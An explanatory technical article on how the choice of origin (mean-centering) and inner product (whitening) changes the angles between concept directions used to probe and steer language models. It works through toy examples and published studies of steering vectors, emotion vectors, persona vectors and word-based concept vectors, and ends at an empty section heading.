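# Mean-centering and whitened inner products for concept directions in probing and steering

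## Concept directions, and why their angles depend on a choice of origin and inner product

A concept direction is a vector that researchers use to represent a concept, such as French text, a fantasy story or female gender, inside a large language model. At each stage of processing a text, the model's intermediate results are lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. If a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, researchers can look for the concept in new text, push the model's output towards it, or measure the angle between its direction and another concept's. That angle depends on the choice of origin and inner product, which researchers often leave unstated. The origin is the point from which the vectors start, and mean-centering moves it by subtracting an average from every vector. The inner product is the rule for computing lengths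 and angles. A common way to change it is whitening, which rescales the space until the data vary equally in every direction.

### Activations and next-token scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. The model assigns a vector to each token position and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. It has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use in experiments, and 3,584 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

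After the last layer the model turns the final activation h into a prediction. Every token y in the vocabulary has a fixed vector γ(y), its unembedding vector, and the token's score is the sum of products h·γ(y) = h₁γ₁ + h₂γ₂ + … . The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total over the vocabulary. Because every token shares the same denominator, the odds between two tokens depend only on a difference of vectors:

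log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

At the last layer, one kind of concept direction follows directly from how logits are computed. For example, moving a final activation along the unembedding vector for "queen" minus the one for "king" raises the logit of "queen" relative to that of "king".

### Directions that stand for concepts

At other layers, researchers estimate directions from examples. To find a direction for fantasy fiction, a researcher can run the model on a few hundred fantasy stories, record the activations at one layer and average them, which gives the raw class mean. Subtracting the average for stories without fantasy gives a difference vector. She can also train a linear probe, a classifier that computes w·x + b from an activation x and labels the text as fantasy when the result is positive. The weight vector w is the probe direction.

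A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it generates text, to change its output. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, averaged activations over 200 short fantasy stories, subtracted the average over a sample of general training text, and added a multiple of the result at layer 25 of Meta's Llama-2 7B. Given the opening of a story about a boy with a football, the unsteered model wrote that he announced a career in the sport, while the steered model wrote that he found a magical fairy in the garden.

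The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it to the discovery in 2013 that, in the word vectors of early neural language models, "king" minus "queen" is roughly "man" minus "woman". They count five papers that had used the phrase by 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025. The strong version, that models represent every concept as a direction, is false on present evidence, because researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that models represent some concepts as directions, has much support, though the support can depend on how a researcher defines the concept. For example, in a model trained on Othello moves, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy,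 but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

Saying that a concept has a direction can mean several things, even when the concept is well-behaved. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three claims: that the differences between matched pairs of words point the same way, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. One vector need not satisfy all three. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only when its author specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset. A claim about the angle between two concepts must also specify the origin and the inner product.

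### Inner products, covariance and whitening

An inner product takes two vectors and returns a number. The usual one is the Euclidean inner product, the sum of products u·v already used for token scores. It determines the length of a vector, ‖u‖ = √(u·u), and the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles), and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

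Much research relies on this cosine. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the cosine between a steering vector and the individual activation differences it was computed from to judge how well the vector represents them. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) correlates the cosine between a concept's text and image steering vectors with how well steering transfers from one medium to the other.

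The Euclidean inner product is not the only choice. Any symmetric positive-definite matrix M (one for which u·Mu > 0 for every non-zero u) defines an inner product u·Mv, with its own lengths and cosines. Using it is equivalent to changing coordinates by multiplying every vector by M^½, the symmetric positive-definite matrix whose square is M, and then taking the Euclidean inner product, since (M^½u)·(M^½v) = u·Mv.

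The most important M here comes from a covariance. For a set of vectors, entry (i, j) of the covariance matrix Σ is the average product of the deviations of coordinates i and j from their means. The diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. A within-class covariance uses deviations from each class's own mean, whereas a total covariance uses deviations from the mean of all the vectors. Whitening multiplies every vector by Σ^(−½), after which the covariance is Σ^(−½) Σ Σ^(−½), the identity matrix, so every coordinate has variance 1 and no two vary together. Ordinary cosines in the whitened space equal cosines in the original space under the activation-whitened inner product u·Σ⁻¹v. This inner product gives less weight to directions along which activations vary more.

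Park and colleagues show that training does not determine the right inner product at the last layer. Suppose we replace every unembedding vector γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β, where A is any invertible matrix and β any fixed vector, and every final activation h by A⁻ᵀh, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. Each token's score then changes by (A⁻ᵀh)·β. This term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it and the probabilities don't change. But A can change the angles between unembedding vectors, and β moves their origin. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the angles. Park and colleagues therefore add the requirement that concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal, and call an inner product that satisfies it causal.

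### Where activations lie

The choice of origin and inner product matters largely because real activations are far from a round cloud centred on zero. If they formed one, the raw class means would have no shared component, and whitening would multiply every vector by the same number, which leaves angles unchanged.

The displacement was already known in static word vectors, an older technique that gave each word one vector regardless of context. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that these vectors have a mean whose length is between a sixth and a half of the average word vector's, and that after subtracting it, the vectors varied mostly along a few directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the activations of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the activations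 of two random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer.

The offset is the component that activations share, as estimated by their mean. Jorgensen and colleagues write an activation as x = αf + b + v, where f is the concept's direction, α its strength in the text, b the offset and v everything else. They measured the offset by the average cosine between pairs of activations, and found it large in the GPT-2 family, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and much smaller but nonzero in Llama-2.

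Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compared the spread of activations across tokens with their shared offset from zero. They averaged the activations for each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens over all its occurrences, then divided the typical distance of these averages from their common centre by that centre's distance from zero. In GPT-2 small, this ratio is about 0.8 through layer 9 and falls to 0.30 at the end. In Gemma-2-2B, it starts above 3 and stays between 0.61 and 0.75 from layer 11 on.

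If two vectors deviate from the offset in unrelated directions, their cosine is about 1/(1 + r²), where r is the ratio of spread to offset. For r = 0.8 this gives 0.61, and for r = 0.3 it gives 0.92. These values are close to the cosines that Ethayarajh reported for GPT-2, although that study measured single words and these ratios come from averages. The offset alone can therefore give two unrelated words a cosine of 0.6.

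Vectors that represent something more specific than a random word show the same effect. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that, for a 32-layer model's activations on 169 demographic profiles, the length of the mean is 0.950 of the average length. This ratio would be 1 if all the activations pointed the same way. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.362 between the centres of activation clusters, which falls to 0.002 after the mean is subtracted.

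Activation variance can also be concentrated in a few directions, depending on the model and layer. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) counts the directions needed to capture 90% of the variance of final-layer activations after subtracting their mean. GPT-2 small needs only two of 768 directions, and GPT-2 medium needs one. Variance is spread more widely in Pythia-70m, which needs 309 of 512, and Qwen2.5-7B, which needs 723 of 3,584. In the middle of the Qwen networks, however, nearly all the variance lies along one direction. Whitening by activation covariance will therefore change angles drastically in some layers of some models and only mildly in others.

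Part of the cause is a small number of coordinates with values one to two orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which Adler and colleagues, following earlier work, call rogue dimensions. They identify 10 in GPT-2 small and 25 among Gemma-2-2B's 2,304. Each takes nearly the same value for every token, so it is part of the offset. But because these values are so large, even small relative changes in them are large in absolute terms, so these coordinates can also dominate the variance. Adler and colleagues cite Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that a single coordinate accounts for about 76% of the expected cosine between two random tokens in GPT-2's final layer.

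### One pair of concepts, three angles

A two-dimensional example shows how this affects a comparison of concepts. Suppose the mean activation over a large body of text, the corpus mean, is (10, 0), and activations within each class of text have covariance diag(4, 1). Two concepts have raw class means A = (12, 1) and B = (12, −1).

The raw class means, (12, 1) and (12, −1), have an inner product of 12·12 − 1·1 = 143 and a squared length of 145 each, so their cosine is 143/145 = 0.986. By this measure the concepts are almost the same. Most of this similarity comes from the corpus mean, which contributes 10 units to the first coordinate of both class means. Subtracting it leaves shifts of (2, 1) and (2, −1), with cosine (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Whitening by the within-class covariance then divides the first coordinate by its standard deviation of 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The shifts become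 (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0.

| Vectors | For A | For B | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw class means | (12, 1) | (12, −1) | 0.986 | 9.5° |
| Shifts from the corpus mean | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.6 | 53° |
| Whitened shifts | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 90° |

The model's weights, activations and next-token probabilities are the same in all three rows. A researcher could report that the two concepts are nearly identical, moderately related or unrelated, and the arithmetic would be correct in each case.

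The whitened cosine of 0 also depends on the variance chosen. If the variance along the first coordinate is s², the whitened cosine is (4 − s²)/(4 + s²). This is 0 only at s² = 4, where the shift along each coordinate equals the standard deviation there. With a variance of 16 it would be −0.6. The choice of mean can change the cosine just as much. Subtracting the grand mean of the two classes, (12, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. This is an instance of an identity that *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves for any number of classes. The difference vector A − B = (0, 2) does not depend on the origin, since any constant cancels in the subtraction, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* points out. Its angle to other vectors still depends on the inner product.

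The effect of a steering vector on a probe's score does not depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, adding the steering vector s = (2, 1) to an activation raises the score of a probe with direction w = (1, 1) by w·s = 3. Whitening here divides the first coordinate by 2, so the steering vector becomes (1, 1), and the probe direction must become (2, 1) to give the same scores as before. The product is still 3. The angle between two steering vectors, or between two probe directions, does depend on the choice of inner product.

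One experiment suggests that the vectors for probing and steering need to be chosen separately, and the best origin and inner product may also differ between the two tasks. At the final layer of GPT-2 small, Quemy added vectors of equal length along different directions and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, in nats (a unit of information). Eight random directions moved them by 0.56 on average, the eight directions of highest variance by 0.12, and eight directions selected for their influence on the output by 6.0. The variance of activations along a direction affects how reliably a probe can read a concept there, but in this model it was a poor guide to the effect of adding a vector along that direction.

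## Subtracting a mean: which mean, and what it removes

In the two-dimensional example, subtracting the corpus mean from the raw class means (12, 1) and (12, −1) gave a cosine of 0.6, and subtracting their grand mean gave −1. Researchers call both operations mean-centering. If μ_A is the raw class mean of a concept A, three subtractions go by that name or do the same job:

- Subtracting a corpus mean gives μ_A − μ_corpus.
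- Subtracting a contrast-class mean gives the difference vector μ_A − μ_B, where B is a chosen set of texts without the concept.
- Subtracting the grand mean gives μ_A − (μ_1 + … + μ_C)/C, where 1 to C are the sibling concepts in a study, such as a list of emotions, and A is one of them.

All three remove the offset, because each of the subtracted means contains it. They differ in what else they remove.

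### The argument for subtracting a corpus mean

Jorgensen and colleagues justify the corpus mean with a short derivation from their decomposition x = αf + b + v (concept, offset and everything else). Averaging n activations from a target dataset, such as a set of fantasy stories, gives

μ_target = ᾱf + b + v̄,

where ᾱ and v̄ are the averages of α and v. If the values of v are independent and average to zero, v̄ shrinks towards zero as n grows, which leaves ᾱf + b. If the average activation over a sample of training text is close to b, subtracting it leaves ᾱf, a vector along the concept's direction.

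They show the offset's effect by reading vectors through the vocabulary, a technique called the logit lens. It takes the inner product of a vector with every token's unembedding vector and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Jorgensen and colleagues applied it to the averages of 200 fantasy, 200 science-fiction and 200 sports stories at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers. These are the top five tokens, some of which are fragments of words:

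| Genre | Raw class mean | Corpus mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce |
| Sci-fi | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar |
| Sports | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant |

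The derivation explains why the lists are identical. The score of token y for a raw class mean is ᾱf·γ(y) + b·γ(y), and b·γ(y) is the same for every genre. When b is much longer than ᾱf, b·γ(y) determines the order of the tokens.

The effect varies by layer. At layer 1, the raw class means already give different words for fantasy and sports, though few of them fit the genre. At layer 40, the lists are again almost the same, but "enchanted" comes sixth for fantasy. This fits the paper's measurement that the offset in GPT-2 XL is small at first and grows over the first few layers.

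### Testing the two assumptions

The first assumption, that everything other than the concept averages to zero, fails for anything else the target texts have in common. GPT-3.5 wrote all 200 fantasy stories from one prompt, which asked for no more than ten lines, so the stories share a narrative form, a length and an author as well as a genre. If the shared form, length and author add a component s, v̄ approaches s instead of zero, and subtracting the corpus mean leaves ᾱf + s, minus whatever part of s is also common in the corpus. More stories from the same prompt would only make v̄ a more precise estimate of s. Neighbouring tokens in a story also have related activations, so the number of stories is a better guide to the sample size than the number of tokens.

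ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, an earlier blog post by the paper's first author, discusses this problem. It models the average for sports stories as sports + stories + offset. Subtracting the corpus mean removes only the offset, and the top tokens included "swirling", "clenched", "pounding" and "flames", which suit dramatic fiction as much as sport. Subtracting the average over stories of several genres should remove the story component too. That gave "applause", "cheering", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley".

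This comparison is anecdotal, and the layer is uncertain. The post labels its centered word lists as layer 29, but the later paper labels the same lists as layer 1 and gives different ones for layer 29, so at least one label is wrong. The algebra is the same at either layer, so subtracting a corpus mean can remove only what the corpus shares with the target texts.

The second assumption is that the average over a sample of training text estimates b. For GPT-2, Jorgensen and colleagues used 200 web texts of fewer than 500 tokens each, from a public reconstruction of the training data. The average over any corpus is b plus whatever that corpus contains on average, so the offset is only defined relative to a corpus. If the corpus contains the concept at strength α₀, the subtraction leaves (ᾱ − α₀)f. This is shorter than ᾱf but points the same way as long as the target texts show the concept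 more strongly. If the corpus contains a lot of something else, such as news reporting, the resulting vector points partly away from news reporting.

Errors in the estimated mean also change the angles between shifts. Suppose the corpus mean in the two-dimensional example is (10, 0) but a researcher estimates it as (10.5, 0). The shifts become (1.5, 1) and (1.5, −1), and their cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.38. A 5% error in the offset changes the cosine by about a third because the offset is much longer than the shifts. Adding more concepts doesn't average the error out, since the same error enters every vector.

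ojorgensen guesses that the offset also lets the model represent how strong a concept is. Layer normalization rescales the activation to a fixed length before each computation, so without an offset 0.5f and 5f would become the same vector, whereas 0.5f + b and 5f + b still point in different directions. If this is right, the offset is part of how the model processes concepts, though it is still not specific to any one of them.

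### Difference vectors have no centered version

As with A − B in the example, the subtracted mean m cancels in any difference vector:

(μ_A − m) − (μ_B − m) = μ_A − μ_B.

The identity holds for every m, even a badly estimated one, as long as the researcher subtracts the same m from both classes. It confirms Jorgensen and colleagues' conjecture that steering methods implicitly mean-center when they subtract a counterpart prompt, such as "Hate" from "Love".

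A difference vector and a corpus-centered vector can still point in different directions. The gap between them is

(μ_A − m) − (μ_A − μ_B) = μ_B − m,

which is the contrast class's own shift from the corpus mean. In the two-dimensional example, the corpus-centered vector for A is (2, 1), the difference vector is (0, 2), and the gap is (2, −1), the shift of B. Whatever makes the contrast texts unusual therefore enters the difference vector with a minus sign. As ojorgensen notes, "Love" minus "Hate" means more love and also less hate, and these are separate changes unless the model represents love and hate as opposite ends of one direction. Contrast texts that match the target texts in everything except the concept cancel the shared component s as well as the offset. Which subtraction makes the better steering vector is a question for experiments.

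Centering does not change the direction of a linear probe. A probe with weights w and bias c, applied to centered activations, computes w·(x − m) + c = w·x + (c − w·m). The same weights with bias c − w·m therefore give the same scores on the original activations.

### The grand mean is a contrast class

Subtracting the grand mean looks like a way of removing what all concepts share, but it is equivalent to a difference of means. Let m = (μ_1 + … + μ_C)/C. Separating concept k from the others gives

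μ_k − m = μ_k − μ_k/C − (1/C) Σ_{c≠k} μ_c
= ((C − 1)/C) · [ μ_k − (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{c≠k} μ_c ].

Grand-mean centering subtracts the average of all C class means from the raw mean of concept k. The result is (C − 1)/C times the one-against-the-rest difference vector, which is the raw mean of concept k minus the average of the other class means. The factor is 1/2 with two concepts and 0.994 with 171. It changes only the vector's length, so scaling the vectors to unit length removes it.

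For example, *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) builds a baseline steering vector by averaging the activations for one of eight topics and subtracting the mean across all eight. It calls this the standard contrastive construction. Because the mean includes the topic itself, the vector is 7/8 of the difference between that topic and the average of the other seven. The vector for "antibiotic" would therefore change if one of the other seven topics were replaced.

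### What the grand mean does to angles

Let u_k = μ_k − m be the grand-mean-centered vectors. They sum to zero, because the sum of the μ_k is C·m. The squared length of their sum is therefore also zero:

0 = ‖Σ u_k‖² = Σ ‖u_k‖² + Σ_{k≠l} u_k·u_l.

If C vectors sum to zero and all have the same length r, their squared lengths add up to Cr², so the inner products over the C(C − 1) ordered pairs of different vectors must add up to −Cr². Dividing by r² and by the number of pairs gives an average cosine of −1/(C − 1), which is −1 for two concepts, −0.5 for three, −0.14 for eight and −0.006 for 171.

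When the lengths differ, the average cosine can be higher than −1/(C − 1) but never lower. The inner products of u_k with the other vectors add up to −‖u_k‖², so every non-zero vector has a negative cosine with at least one other. Centering on the grand mean therefore gives every concept an "opposite", whatever the model has learned. The same holds after whitening, because the proof uses only the general properties of an inner product.

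With two concepts the lengths are always equal, and the result is exact. That is why the grand mean (12, 0) makes A and B perfect opposites. A third concept D can change this without any change to A or B:

| Concepts in the set | Grand mean | A centered | B centered | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | (12, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| A, B and D = (15, 0) | (13, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0 |
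| A, B and D = (18, 0) | (14, 0) | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | 0.6 |

The relation between A and B goes from opposite to orthogonal to similar, depending on what else is on the researcher's list.

Neuroscientists met the same problem in brain imaging. To compare a brain region's responses to different stimuli, they record the response in many small volumes of tissue, called voxels, and correlate the patterns. Many first subtracted each voxel's mean response over all the stimuli, to remove a pattern common to all of them. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, simulated responses to faces and houses in two halves of an experiment. They set the correlation between the two face patterns to 0.7 and all the others to 0.3, so the two house patterns shared only the common pattern.

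After Garrido and colleagues subtracted the mean, the response patterns for faces and houses had a correlation of exactly −1 within each half of the data. Across the halves, the correlation for houses rose to equal the one for faces, which made the region appear to respond to both equally reliably. They conclude that the mean over conditions is a poor estimate of the common pattern, because it also includes what is specific to each condition. They also conclude that such negative correlations are not evidence of opposing activity. Tests of whether the region distinguishes the two stimuli remain valid after the subtraction.

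They advise against subtracting the mean in most analyses, except when all conditions covary extremely strongly. Many language model layers would qualify for this exception, since the offset alone can push the cosines of raw class means close to 1. Instead of subtracting the mean of the concepts being compared, a researcher can estimate the offset from other texts, such as a general corpus. The centered vectors then need not sum to zero, and the cosines between them don't change when concepts are added or removed.

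### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic used the grand mean to study emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, since the emotion should be apparent by then, and averaged these over the 1,200 stories for each emotion. They then subtracted the mean across emotions from each emotion's average.

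They then removed some variation unrelated to emotion from the emotion vectors. They ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, computed the principal components of its activations, and projected out enough of them to explain 50% of the variance. Their qualitative findings held without this step. Projection is linear, so vectors that summed to zero before it still do afterwards.

In the resulting map of cosines, fear is close to anxiety and joy is close to excitement. Joy and sadness have a negative cosine, which the authors interpret as a sign of opposite valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is). With 171 emotions, centering forces the average cosine down only to about −0.006, so a strongly negative cosine for a particular pair does reflect how the emotions are arranged, but only relative to the average emotion. Every story in the dataset is emotional, so subtracting the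 grand mean removes whatever emotional stories have in common. Joy and sadness could both be far from neutral text in the same direction and still come out as opposites, just as A and B do when measured from their own mean.

Other results in the study do not depend on which mean the authors subtracted. They ran a principal component analysis (PCA) on the emotion vectors, which finds the main directions along which they differ. PCA subtracts the mean of its inputs, so subtracting another constant vector beforehand has no effect. The leading component explains 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, position on this component correlates at 0.81 with how pleasant people judged the emotion to be. This is better evidence for a valence direction than the sign of any single cosine. Distances between emotion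 vectors also stay the same, since ‖(μ_k − m) − (μ_l − m)‖ = ‖μ_k − μ_l‖.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, represent character traits such as sycophancy. Lambert (2025) describes the procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given a trait's name and description, one language model writes pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair eliciting the trait and the other suppressing it. The model under study then answers under both kinds of prompt. The researchers average its activations over the tokens of each response, then subtract the mean for responses that suppress the trait from the mean for responses that exhibit it.

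This is a contrast-class subtraction, so the offset cancels, along with anything else both kinds of response share. But the contrast class is not neutral. A sycophancy vector built this way points from responses that avoid flattery to responses that flatter, and the model's ordinary behavior may lie anywhere between them.

The choice of contrast class also affects how to interpret the angles between vectors. Lambert reports that Feng and colleagues used this procedure to build ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions of personality that psychologists use. The vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" have a cosine of −0.843. If the prompts that suppress outgoing behavior produce solitary behavior, both vectors compare nearly the same two groups of responses in opposite order. With exactly the same groups, the cosine would be −1 in any model. The observed −0.843 is therefore weak evidence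 that the model represents the two traits as one direction. The small cosines between vectors for different dimensions are more informative, because the procedure does not force them to be small.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of subtraction on the same data, one of which removes the mean across a set of role vectors. To build these vectors, they asked three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 responses. A second model judged how fully each response took on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. When they subtracted the mean of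 these vectors and ran PCA, the leading component had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other.

They also measured where each model's default Assistant, the character it plays when nobody asks for another, falls along the leading component. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from an end. The choice of mean does not affect this number, because subtracting a constant shifts the roles and the Assistant by the same amount.

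The Assistant Axis is the default Assistant's mean activation minus the mean of the fully role-playing vectors. Here the sibling mean is the contrast for a vector outside the set. The axis has a cosine above 0.71 with the leading component at each model's middle layer. Both directions still depend on the list of roles, which the authors developed with Claude Sonnet 4. A list with more consultants and fewer ghosts would move the mean towards the Assistant and could change the axis's direction.

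### Word-based concept vectors

The simplest way to build a concept vector is to use a single word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether Claude models can report on concepts that a researcher has added to their activations. For each word, such as "dust" or "trumpets", Lindsey recorded the activation at the last token before the model's reply to "Tell me about {word}", then subtracted the mean activation over 100 baseline words in the same request. The baseline words include "desks", "vinegar" and "justice", and do not overlap with the 50 concept words of the main experiments.

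The baseline mean resembles a corpus mean over a very narrow corpus. Subtracting it removes the offset at that token position, the effect of the request's wording, and whatever a typical noun adds. Subtracting a mean over web text would leave the effect of the wording in every concept vector and make the vectors look alike. But the baseline is a good match only for words similar to those used to compute it. If a researcher subtracted it from the activations for 50 famous people, each vector would keep a component for being a person, which would give the 50 vectors positive cosines with one another.

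Averaging here also helps only the baseline, which is a mean over 100 words. The concept is represented by a single activation from one prompt, so any idiosyncrasy of that activation, such as an effect of the word's spelling, goes into the concept vector undiminished.

Other studies have adopted the method with variations:

- *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) averages over all the tokens of the word or phrase before subtracting the mean over 100 words.
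- *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses the prompt "Here is a word:", a baseline of 99 words and vectors scaled to unit length. It then sets the strength relative to the median length of the model's activations on ordinary sentences.
- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies Lindsey's prompt to 500 words in Google's Gemma 3 27B, with a baseline of 100 unrelated nouns, and keeps the vectors' original lengths.

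The 500 vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* have an average pairwise cosine of 0.032. If they had equal lengths and were centered on their own grand mean, the average could not be positive. The cosines have a standard deviation of 0.281, so the near-zero average does not mean that the concepts are mostly unrelated. Cosines between random directions in the model's 5,376-dimensional activation space would have a standard deviation of only about 0.014. The observed spread is 20 times larger, about what random vectors in 13 dimensions would produce. Subtracting a mean has removed the shared component, but the vectors still vary mostly along a small number of directions.

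## Whether mean-centered steering works better than difference vectors

Mean-centered vectors have steered better than raw class means in direct comparisons, though not at every layer. There is little evidence on whether subtracting a corpus mean works better than subtracting the mean of a contrast class. On one benchmark, subtracting the grand mean of many concepts worked better than subtracting the mean of a single neutral class. But a grand-mean-centered vector is a rescaled difference vector between one concept and the others, so that benchmark compared two choices of contrast class.

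### Centered vectors and raw class means

An activation already contains the offset, so adding a raw class mean mostly adds more of it. In the two-dimensional example, adding the raw class mean for concept A, (12, 1), to an activation at the corpus mean, (10, 0), gives (22, 1), which is only 2.6° from the original direction. Adding the centered vector (2, 1), scaled to the same length as the raw mean, gives (20.8, 5.4), which is 14.5° from the original direction. The angle matters because layer normalization rescales the activation before the next computation, so changing only the length has little effect there.

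Adding the raw mean never turns the activation by more than 4.8°, however large the multiple, while adding the centered vector can turn it by up to 26.6°.

Jorgensen and colleagues compared uncentered and centered steering vectors for making GPT-2 small's output less toxic. The uncentered vector was the average activation over "loving" texts written by GPT-3.5, and the centered vector was that average minus the corpus mean. They gave the model the first half of toxic internet comments, let it write the rest, and used classifiers to measure the toxicity and positive sentiment of the continuations. For each vector, they searched for the settings that gave the least toxic output. The centered vector produced less toxic and more positive text.

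Both vectors came from the same texts, so the comparison isolates the effect of centering. But GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the search minimized only toxicity, so it didn't penalize settings that made the text incoherent.

Their clearest numerical result comes from function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2023. Adding a function vector to a model's activations should make the model do a task without examples in the prompt. The simplest version is the average activation at the last token of prompts that demonstrate the task, such as "hot:cold, old:" for antonyms. Given a vector for naming capitals and the prompt "England:", the model should answer "London".

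Jorgensen and colleagues tested subtracting a corpus mean from the steering vector on six tasks in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 15, this raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French. Antonyms, capitalization, past tenses and plurals improved only slightly. The uncentered vector was also a weak baseline, since Todd and colleagues had used it as the baseline for their more complicated method.

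Centering improved accuracy at most, but not all, layers of GPT-J. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where activations are most anisotropic, meaning most strongly displaced from zero in a common direction. However, changes in anisotropy from layer to layer did not predict where centering helped.

One possible reason is that a corpus mean is a poor estimate of what function-vector prompts have in common. The vectors come from the last token of short, list-like prompts, while the corpus mean averages over ordinary running text. Subtracting it therefore leaves a component for the list format in every function vector. That component could be useful, because it may lead the model to give the one-word answers the tasks require. If so, the best reference for a function vector would leave some of the shared structure in place.

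Jorgensen and colleagues also steered GPT-2 small from one story genre to another, but they compared centered steering only with no steering. They cut fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories in half and had the model continue each for 80 tokens while they added a vector for a different genre at layer 3. The model used more words typical of the new genre and fewer typical of the old one.

The typical words for each genre were word stems that occurred at least twice in that genre's stories and never in the others. The steering vectors came from the same stories. If GPT-3.5 had reused a character's name across its fantasy stories, for example, a vector that made the model write that name would have counted as steering towards fantasy.

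### A corpus mean or a contrast class

The toxicity experiment also included a difference vector, the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". The corpus-centered vector from loving texts did better on both toxicity and sentiment. But the two vectors differ in their data as well as their reference, because the centered vector averages over a whole dataset and the difference vector uses only one pair of words. Any quirk in how the model processes "Love" or "Hate" therefore affects the difference vector. A fairer test would subtract the average over a matching set of hateful texts from the average over the loving ones.

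In the same experiment, Jorgensen and colleagues averaged activations over non-toxic comments from the dataset that supplied their toxic prompts, then subtracted the corpus mean. Steering with this vector reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive, which suggests that the choice of target texts gives some control over side effects. But internet comments differ from general web text in length, tone and subject, and subtracting the corpus mean leaves these differences in the vector. Subtracting the average over toxic comments from the same dataset instead would cancel them.

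The best argument for subtracting a corpus mean is that it requires only texts that show the target concept. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that fantasy, for example, has no obvious opposite to subtract. However, a contrast class doesn't have to be an opposite. In the earlier blog post, ojorgensen steered GPT-2 small with the average over fantasy stories minus the average over sports stories, and the boy with the football then went to a lake and met a magical creature. This is a single example, and the post also gives only one for corpus-mean centering, in which a vector from Shakespearean text made GPT-2 small write about a maiden and her fair queen. The post also quotes the researchers who introduced the love-minus-hate vector, who say that in their experience paired additions preserve the model's capabilities better. That would favor a contrast class.

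The purpose of the steering also matters. To turn a sports story into a fantasy story, a researcher wants to remove sports as well as add fantasy, and subtracting the sports vector from the fantasy vector does both. Centering the two vectors first makes no difference, because the mean cancels. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses this cancellation to show that its steering vectors are equivalent to difference vectors. A researcher who wants to add fantasy to any kind of text has no particular concept to remove, so the corpus mean is the more natural reference.

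### The grand mean or one neutral class

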